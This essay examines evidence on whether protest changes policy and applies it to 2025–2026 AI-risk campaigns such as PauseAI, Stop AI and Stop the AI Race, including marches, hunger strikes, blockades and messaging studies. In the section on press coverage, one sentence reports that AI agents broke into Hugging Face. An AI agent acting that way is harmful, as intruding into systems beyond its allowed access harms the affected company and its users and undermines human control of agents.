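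Richard Nixon, the Republican, narrowly beat Hubert Humphrey that year. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, and Humphrey won about 75% of the runs. The simulation uses a fairly cautious effect of about two points. But it assumes that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon, and some may have gone to George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate.

The rainfall evidence supports only the half of Wasow's argument about violent protest. For nonviolent protest, he compared each county with itself over time and with similar counties elsewhere. This cannot rule out that places near peaceful marches were becoming more Democratic for other reasons. It is still decent evidence, and he also offers a believable mechanism. Front-page headlines about civil rights rose with nonviolent protest, and headlines about riots rose with violent protest. When police attacked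 peaceful marchers, newspapers covered the protest more and remained sympathetic to it. Civil-rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers.

The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem also rose quickly, from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in the middle of 1963, then fell almost as fast. Most of that attention had gone by the time Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964. Protest may therefore have helped to put the bill on the agenda, but legislators and President Johnson had to get it passed after public attention had peaked.

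Not all research finds that violence backfires. Ryan Enos and two co-authors found that the 1992 Los Angeles riots mobilised some voters and moved them left on education ballot measures. Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are a poor guide to today, because racial tension was then close to its peak and the destruction far exceeded anything recent.

### How far the rainfall results go

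Weather studies share some weaknesses. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent tests. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has also listed nearly 200 variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might connect rain to politics independently of protest. This problem matters more for studies of rain over long periods than for a study of a single day in April, but it is a good reason not to rely on one result.

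Newer research suggests that the Tea Party may have been unusual. The economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the climate. Most caused a burst of online activity but had almost no measurable effect on people's views or votes. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. Researchers are also more likely to study famous movements, and journals are probably more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. The average protest therefore very probably achieves less than the well-known cases suggest.

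The Tea Party had advantages that many movements lack. National organisations such as Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks were ready to take in the people who turned up, an election was 19 months away, and one of the two main parties wanted their votes. A movement without these advantages would probably gain fewer votes from protests of the same size.

### The 3.5% rule

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, and Maria Stephan studied violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world since 1900. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and the violent ones about 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's largest event, which would be about 12 million people in the United States or 2.4 million in Britain. Activists often quote the 3.5% figure, which *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson,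 2019) brought to a wide audience. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, for building part of its strategy on it.

Chenoweth has since cautioned, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), that the figure describes past movements rather than setting a target. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 drew more than 6% of the population and failed. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and a campaign that gets there without building wider support may well fail. Alexei Anisin, cited in the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, argues that the original data left out some failed nonviolent uprisings, which would have made nonviolence look more successful than it was. Chenoweth and a colleague have since widened the data. Success has also become rarer, and Harvard's Ash Center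 says governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010.

Even if the rule were reliable, it would be weak evidence about AI laws. The campaigns in the data mostly aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Such a campaign succeeds when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, and a crowd of 3.5% of the population matters partly because it includes many of their friends and relatives. A government doesn't need soldiers to leave AI unregulated. Voters in a democracy can also remove their leaders at the next election, so the leaders can let a march pass and wait to see whether voters still care about the issue by then.

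On 15 February 2003, between 750,000 people (the police estimate) and two million (the organisers' estimate) marched in London against invading Iraq. The larger figure is about 3.4% of Britain's population. Britain joined the invasion five weeks later, and Tony Blair's government won the next election with a smaller majority. The Tea Party rallies drew less than 0.3% of Americans but still seem to have changed some votes.

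The idea that a large crowd is a sign of broader support does carry over. Mass participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg", as Chenoweth writes in a passage quoted by the Commons Library. This is a reason to count a movement's supporters as well as its marchers.

### Do extreme tactics help or hurt?

A small group can get attention by blocking a road or damaging property. *The Activist's Dilemma*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, argues that the tactics that attract the most attention also tend to lose the most sympathy. The paper reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who learned of protests they saw as harmful or highly disruptive identified less with the cause.

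Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, studied how a movement's radical flank affects support for its moderate groups. A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more disruptive tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about a campaign group that used either peaceful or radical tactics. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

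In the first experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood lowered average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. The radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. In the second experiment, on climate change, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale, and people said they were more willing to sign the moderates' petition or go to their events. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison with the radicals.

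These findings are compatible because extreme tactics harm the group that uses them but may help other groups that the public can tell apart from it. The experiments made the groups easy to tell apart, since participants read about two named groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour a contrast. In real politics, opponents try to blur the difference, and a legislator who dislikes a movement can blame all of it for the worst behaviour of any member. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found the effect less consistently in two further experiments, reported in *The Radical Flank*. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment about university catering, while in an American one about fracking the result was lower support for the radicals.

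Radical demands had a different effect from radical tactics. In the animal-rights experiment, calling for an end to all use of animals made a group much less popular than calling for better farms did (2.53 against 4.46), and did not clearly raise support for the moderate group. Some AI groups want a pause and others want audits, and the experiment gives little reason to think that demanding a pause makes audits more popular with the public. It doesn't show whether the demand changes what legislators will accept in a negotiation, which is a separate and more common argument for making large demands.

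Evidence from real campaigns is more mixed. Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that it got far more press coverage than Greenpeace, but that newspapers mostly wrote about crime and disruption. Over two years, about a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on the group used the word "eco-zealots". The protests did not turn the public against climate policy, and they made new oil licences a subject that politicians had to address. Just Stop Oil claimed victory when it ended its protests in 2025, but Labour had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and had other reasons to do so. Courts sentenced five of the activists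 to four or five years in prison.

*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that public concern in Germany rose after protests, and did not find that confrontational ones backfired. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* notes that studies with contradictory results often use different methods. The results may differ because an experiment shows people a protest they might never have heard of, while a survey after a real protest also reflects other news. The evidence suggests that disruptive protests make the protesters unpopular, rarely do much damage to support for the policy itself, and bring attention that the protesters cannot control.

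### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for the campaign for an AI treaty is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. Like PauseAI's demand, the proposal was simple and did not ask any country to stop alone.

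The campaign for a nuclear freeze spread quickly. In March 1982 about 160 Vermont towns endorsed a freeze at their annual meetings. On 12 June up to a million people, about 0.4% of the US population, marched in New York for disarmament, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn ten states voted on a freeze and nine approved it. Nearly 11 million people, about 60% of those voting, voted in favour, and support in national polls was usually 70% or more.

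Congress was less enthusiastic. The House rejected the campaign's resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. It passed a weakened version by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after the midterm elections had brought in more Democrats. But three weeks later the House released money to test the MX, a new long-range missile, so some members had evidently voted to please the campaign without stopping any weapons. The Senate set the resolution aside that October by 58 to 40. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, backed a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan. Most voters agreed with Mondale about the freeze, but the economy and many other issues mattered more to them.

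Reagan never accepted a freeze, and he began deploying new missiles in Western Europe in November 1983 despite huge protests there. But his policy still changed a good deal. In 1981 his administration was in no hurry to negotiate over long-range weapons, and some officials talked as if the country could fight and survive a nuclear war. By April 1982 he was saying that nobody could win one, and talks on long-range weapons began that June. In January 1984 he gave a much friendlier speech about the Soviet Union. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, signed a treaty to destroy all of both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

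Historians disagree about why. Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters in America and Europe much of the credit. He cites Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who later recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to its weapons budget and possibly to Reagan's re-election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that the campaign made the administration open talks in 1982 sooner than it wanted to. The timing supports him, because Reagan announced his proposal in May, two months after the Vermont votes.

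Paul Lettow, by contrast, argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and always meant to negotiate once he had rebuilt American strength. If so, protest changed at most the timing. Beth Fischer dates the main change to the end of 1983 and attributes it to fear of accidental war, after a NATO exercise that seems to have alarmed Soviet leaders. Reagan had also just seen *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The campaign may have contributed indirectly, since it had helped make nuclear war a subject that a television network wanted to cover.

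Gorbachev's role is harder for Wittner's side to explain. In 1981 Reagan offered to give up the same kind of missiles in Europe, but the Soviet government refused. It accepted only after Gorbachev took power and American missiles had arrived. Reagan's defenders say the protesters would have removed his best bargaining chip if they had succeeded, which is a serious objection to the European campaigns against the missiles. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a mutual freeze, though a freeze would have left the existing Soviet missiles in place. In support of Wittner's side, some scholars argue that Western scientists and peace activists influenced Gorbachev's thinking, including his decision to stop Soviet nuclear tests in 1985.

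Pressure from the freeze campaign probably brought forward the 1982 talks and softened Reagan's language. It also helped Congress to limit the MX to 50 missiles, when Reagan had wanted 100. It is much less likely to have caused the 1987 treaty. Berglund and colleagues cite research on American peace and antinuclear movements which found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. The freeze campaign had the support of the public and, from 1983, the House, but not of the Senate or the president, and only the president could negotiate with Moscow.

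## What have protests about AI risk achieved?

Protests about AI risk are recent and small. The largest so far drew at most about 1,000 people, compared with up to a million at the 1982 nuclear freeze march. But the crowds in London have grown quickly, and there have been enough protests to look at what followed them.

### Pickets and hunger strikes

PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, when a handful of people stood outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. A year later it organised protests in 13 countries before an AI summit in Seoul, but only about 20 people came to the one in London. In June 2025 perhaps 75 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI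 safety become a mass movement?*

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had written to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to stop developing frontier AI. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside DeepMind. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported three strikers in all. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reported that Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. Trazzi hoped enough such statements would lead to a coordinated pause.

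Trazzi fasted for a week and Reichstadter for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Business Insider and The Verge covered them, but that neither of the AI companies they were protesting against responded.

A hunger strike demands about as much sacrifice as peaceful protest can, so on Hill's theory it is a very believable signal. But it shows only how much one person cares. Trazzi took Gandhi as a model, though Gandhi had millions of followers whose anger British officials feared. Prisoners who refuse food can also embarrass a government, because it is responsible for keeping them alive. Anthropic and DeepMind did not face a mass following like Gandhi's, and they were not responsible for keeping the strikers alive.

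The strikes may still have mattered because Reichstadter's example inspired Trazzi, who later founded Stop the AI Race, the group behind most of the American marches of 2026. Madestam and colleagues found something similar for the Tea Party rallies, which seem to have worked mainly by bringing organisers together.

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was on day ten when Pho (2026) reported on it in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis), he also wants Anthropic to put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" into lobbying for a treaty, and to warn users of its products that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic had sold shares to the public four days before the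 strike began, and its shareholders would very probably sue if it gave away most of its revenue. The warning to users is the only one of these demands that a company could easily meet.

### The marches of 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns mostly on AI's present harms, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives about 300 at the peak, and 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count. The marchers wanted chief executives to publicly back a pause, and they criticised the British government for passing no new law.

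Three weeks later nearly 200 people marched with Stop the AI Race in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They wanted every chief executive to commit to pausing if all the other major developers credibly did the same. The group marched again on 11 July with the same demand. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put that crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* used the San Francisco Chronicle's lower figure.

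On 17 September, dozens of people marched from the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. They asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

On 14 November Stop the AI Race announced protests in about 20 cities, days before Donald Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen. The protesters wanted the two leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Metro Libre's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported about 150 people in San Francisco and, by the organisers' count, about 100 in Paris.

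Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over its approach to safety.

Two days later PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to ask for an international treaty that would pause the training of the most advanced models. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of marchers, while Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about 1,000. Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ* also gives the higher figure, which it takes from a correspondent of the Russian state agency TASS. The last two articles quote a marcher making the same comparison with the ban on CFCs, so their figure probably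 comes from one reporter.

### Is attendance doubling every seven months?

PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 700 by 21 November. A crowd of 1,000 on that date would mean that attendance had doubled every five months, and a crowd of 400, one way to read "hundreds", would mean that it had doubled every 21 months.

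The February figure also needs adjusting, because perhaps half of that crowd came with Pull the Plug. If PauseAI UK brought only 150 people in February, even 400 in November means its turnout doubled about every six months. Over a longer period, turnout grew from about 20 people in late 2023 to between 400 and 1,000 three years later, doubling every six to eight months. The estimate is therefore a fair description of London so far.

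The estimate that attendance doubles every seven months is much weaker as a forecast. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, does not want people to treat seven months as an exact figure. He also says that turnout depends on how much work goes into organising, and that one protest in February 2025 was small because he was busy. A group of 20 people can double several times by recruiting people who already agree with it, but this gets harder once most of them have joined. Attendance in San Francisco has not grown in the same way. Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people there in March, between 200 and 400 in July, and about 150 in November, though by then it was also running protests in other cities.

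PauseAI UK has described two ways it might win, and both need far more people than it has. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, 20 in each constituency, press MPs whenever AI comes up in Parliament. The UK has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 volunteers. In early 2026 the group had about 20 people who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked. If numbers doubled every seven months, growing from 100 to 10,000 would take almost four years. Miller put the chance of getting there before AI transforms the world at about 20% with the group's current staff and funding, and about 50% with ten staff.

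In the other scenario, a serious AI disaster frightens the public, a million people march through Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. On the present trend, attendance would take almost six years to grow from 1,000 to a million. If the disaster came two years from now, the trend alone would have brought attendance to about 11,000, so the disaster would have to multiply it by about 90. This is possible. Millions of Americans joined the Black Lives Matter protests within weeks of George Floyd's death, and few of them had belonged to any group beforehand. But a million marchers might still not be enough, since a march of about that size did not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq.

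### What changed afterwards

The clearest result is press coverage. MIT Technology Review, the Wall Street Journal and The Independent all covered the February march in London, which is a lot of coverage for 300 people. News about AI also brings people to the protests. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week in September when Coxon warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which reposts a Guardian report. If politicians become more worried after such a month, the same news may have influenced both them and the marchers.

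PauseAI UK has also gained some access to politicians. In August 2025, two months after the picket at DeepMind, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter criticising the company for not letting the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Later that year, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Of all the changes in companies' behaviour, this is the one campaigners are most likely to have helped cause. Google may have planned it anyway, since the institute was already testing other companies' models before release. If campaigners did influence Google, the politicians' signatures probably mattered more than the picket.

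In December 2025 the group helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety, and it believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment the group had written for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The group got these results mainly by writing to and meeting politicians. Protests may have helped by bringing in the volunteers who did this work, but a group of the same size could have done it without marching.

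Company leaders have said little in reply to the protesters. In January 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". Trazzi had gone on hunger strike the previous September to hear something like this, and Stop the AI Race cites the answer on its website. But there is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted the question, and Hassabis has not committed to specific terms. Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. That matches the protesters' main complaint, but Anthropic filed the prospectus before they gathered outside on 19 November.

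It is hard to connect any law to these protests. The marchers in San Francisco in March and July were not mainly asking for one, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI. The most suggestive timing was recently in London, where Burnham warned senior MPs about AI and announced his Cabinet committee nine days after the march ended outside his door. But the AI Security Institute's letter, the cyberattack and his talks with AI companies probably each mattered more to him than a march of at most about 1,000 people. He has also not called for the pause the marchers wanted.

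### Companies or governments?

Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a minister, so protesters who target a company have to influence it through its staff, customers or investors. Trazzi told Transformer that a single day's protest does not put pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". Staff are the most promising audience, because a frontier AI company depends on a few thousand skilled people who could easily find other work. In September the marchers in San Francisco asked staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign.

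There is little sign that protests about AI risk work. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs an awareness campaign on AI risk, doubted that the November protest would influence Anthropic's employees much, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.7 trillion that day. Coxon resigned in September, but he was an insider with his own safety concerns, and nothing suggests that a picket persuaded him.

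The conditional pause answers the usual objection that a company which stops alone only gives its rivals the lead. A chief executive could promise to pause without giving up any advantage, because the promise would apply only if every major developer in the world stopped, including those in China. That might never happen, so the promise is easy to make. Its main value would be to governments, which could negotiate a treaty more easily if the companies had already said they would accept one.

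Several organisers now doubt that companies can be the main target of protest. In July Trazzi told the marchers that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". Enikos reported that a former software engineer at the November protest argued that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. Clémence Peyrot, who runs Pause IA in France, told AFP that people cannot trust companies to guarantee their safety and that states must agree a treaty. Even Stop AI, which used to concentrate on OpenAI, has turned to San Francisco's legislators. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, said of the legislators that "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

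The protests have shifted from companies to governments, in line with these doubts. Stop the AI Race addressed chief executives in March and July, the city government in September, and Trump and Xi in November. PauseAI UK protested at company offices in February and at Downing Street in November.

Protesting outside companies may still be worthwhile. In the earlier inequality, M is the number of votes that opponents' money can move, and some of that money comes from people who work in the industry. If Anthropic lobbied for a ban on recursive self-improvement, as Coxon wants, a legislator who backed one would have less to fear. But Trazzi has pointed out that industry leaders had already asked the US government to regulate AI and been rebuffed. If the government would keep rejecting such requests, winning over more companies would achieve little in Washington.

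Some of the governments were also poorly chosen. San Francisco cannot do much about training that happens in data centres elsewhere, so a local state of emergency would be mostly symbolic. Trump has no reason to fear losing votes in Paris or Berlin, and Xi does not face competitive elections. Downing Street is a much better target, because many of the marchers can vote against the governing party and Burnham's government could pass a law. But London alone has 75 constituencies, so 1,000 marchers who all lived there would average about 13 per MP.

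### Blockades, threats and violence

PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law during protests. Reichstadter and the other founder of Stop AI met through PauseAI and bonded over civil disobedience. On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. They wanted the company to close and the government to ban AI that is smarter than humans. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that the police offered to let them continue protesting on the pavement, and arrested three people who refused to move.

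Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary, and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, testified for her. The jury rejected the argument in June 2026, and in August she began a two-week sentence, of which she had to serve seven days. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* says she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

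Kaufmyn's sentence drew far wider coverage than the blockade had. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes Krueger suggesting that she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". But Parks's arrest led to change because most of Montgomery's Black residents then boycotted the city's buses for over a year, while a court case against segregation went ahead. About 20 people came to the press conference where Stop AI announced Kaufmyn's sentence, and nobody has organised a boycott of OpenAI on the scale of Montgomery's.

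Others have since used similar tactics. In August 2026 about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance on the day its shares began trading, and police arrested about four people. Pull the Plug has about 300 members and interrupts industry events. One member stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and gave a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. The speech reached far more people than any of the marches did in person, though liking a post takes almost no effort and politicians can learn very little from it.

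Apart from the protests, there have also been threats and violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an attacker fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home over plans for data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects more of this if governments ignore demands for accountability.

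Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, warned in September 2025 that popular campaigning "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". These organisations need officials to take their advice seriously, and an official who connects them with a threat or a padlocked door may stop listening. Fournes, of PauseAI, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" because he thinks it would let AI companies call all their critics criminals. He concludes that protest must be orderly, while Leicht argues against building a mass movement at all.

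Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, replies that confrontation can help a movement as well as hurt it, though she accepts that violence can tarnish the whole movement. Her example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the blockades, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing much more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Energy prices also rose steeply from late 2021, which would have made insulation more popular even without protest.

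The experiments on radical flanks described earlier suggest that moderate groups suffer less when the public can tell them apart from the radicals. AI protest groups are hard to tell apart. Stop AI and Stop the AI Race have almost the same name, and PauseAI organised its February march with Pull the Plug, which now disrupts events in a way PauseAI rejects. A busy legislator is unlikely to learn the differences. Think tanks that never march are easier to distinguish, so they probably have less to lose than Leicht fears.

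The lockdown and the attacks in April did not stop PauseAI from recruiting, and its London march in November was probably its largest. But Leicht is mainly concerned about officials and advisers, who may react differently from people already inclined to protest. A better test would be whether officials met moderate groups less often after April.

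## Which AI harms move people to act, and does a broad coalition weaken the demand?

Most of the marches described above were about the danger that AI will kill everyone, and they were small. Opponents of data centres complain about water, noise and electricity bills, and they have filled town halls. Two research teams have tested whether the message explains part of the difference in turnout.

### A British trial and an American survey

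In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, testing 11 arguments about AI on subjects from surveillance to human extinction. The lab registered its plans in advance, which made selective reporting harder. Participants read about a harm and then said how willing they were to act on it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, draws on the lab's scores out of 100. Environmental damage came first with 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and extinction came last with 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

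The scores very probably rank the arguments against one another, since the top one scored exactly 100. A score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14% of people would act. Even if 30% of readers were willing to act on the environment and 24% on extinction, a relative scale could put the two far apart. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With around a quarter of them signing the petition, a gap of up to seven percentage points between two arguments could be due to chance. The difference between first and last place is probably real, but the order in the middle is less certain.

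In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the lab reports that anger was the emotion most closely linked to action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab randomised the arguments but not the emotions, so people who were already inclined to act may be angrier. Still, a data centre gives people something specific to be angry about. Its developer must apply for planning permission and often a water permit, which officials can refuse, while no one needs permission to build superintelligence.

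Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, helped to produce. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which would make the respondent most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

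This method forces people to choose, so they cannot call everything important. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The method also cannot show whether any of the messages would have moved anyone.

Extinction came last in both studies, but their results on jobs differ. One reason may be that the American survey had no environmental theme for jobs to compete with. Another possible reason comes from Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way might pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and still not write to anybody.

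### Why extinction might be a poor recruiting message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The team acknowledges that it is applying findings from other fields and has no direct experiments on AI.

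The first explanation doesn't easily account for the success of *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war that depressed Ronald Reagan. The film was entirely about mass death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a success. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that warnings about AI extinction struggle mainly because people can't picture it. If so, the message could work better as AI systems cause more visible accidents, whereas a general reluctance to think about death would not go away.

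They also use Google searches to argue that years of warnings have failed. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letters and Britain's AI Safety Summit, while searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This evidence is suggestive, but people can worry about something without searching for it. Reported survey results also conflict. The founder's essay cites the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public attitudes to AI, for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, cite its research to say that concern held steady at around 60%. The two sets of figures probably come from different questions.

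### What stated willingness does not show

People can misjudge what will move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial with Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Each user saw one version of an advertisement during the week before a local talk. Earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but blunt exhortations drew more clicks, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Pictures meant to signal that everyone was welcome drew fewer clicks than pictures of climate damage. Clicks are better evidence than survey answers, but clicking takes little effort and doesn't show how many people attended the talks.

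*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's pitch to funders on Manifund, lists the danger that messages that work in an experiment will fail in real campaigns. The petition partly addresses this, because signing it was a real act, though one that took little effort.

Averages also hide the few readers who become volunteers, the people a campaign most needs. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who read about data centres becomes a regular volunteer, compared with three in 1,000 who read about extinction. With 315 readers of each argument, the expected numbers of volunteers would be 0.3 and 0.9. A trial of this size could not detect the difference, even though the extinction message would bring in three times as many volunteers. The jump in PauseAI's sign-ups after Jacob Coxon's warning in September is some evidence for such an effect, but it followed a burst of national news coverage,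 which a paragraph in a survey cannot reproduce.

A longer argument may also work better than a short message. In March 2026 organisers surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, so the subject at least did not put them off. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, and the survey measured their beliefs that day, not what they did later.

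Campaigners seem able to warn about extinction without drawing concern away from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. It is harder to say whether people who join a campaign for different reasons will want the same law.

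### The case for a broad coalition

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the best-known warnings about AI, including existential risk, have little to do with most people's material lives. It wants campaigners to work with unions and environmental-justice groups on harms that people already feel, such as those from data centres and from companies that use personal data to set prices and wages. It sees data centres as an especially promising issue because free-market groups and progressives both object to the tax breaks that builders receive.

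Some people who worry mainly about superintelligence have drawn a similar conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required social media creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation. The fellowship is part of a drive to warn the public about human extinction.

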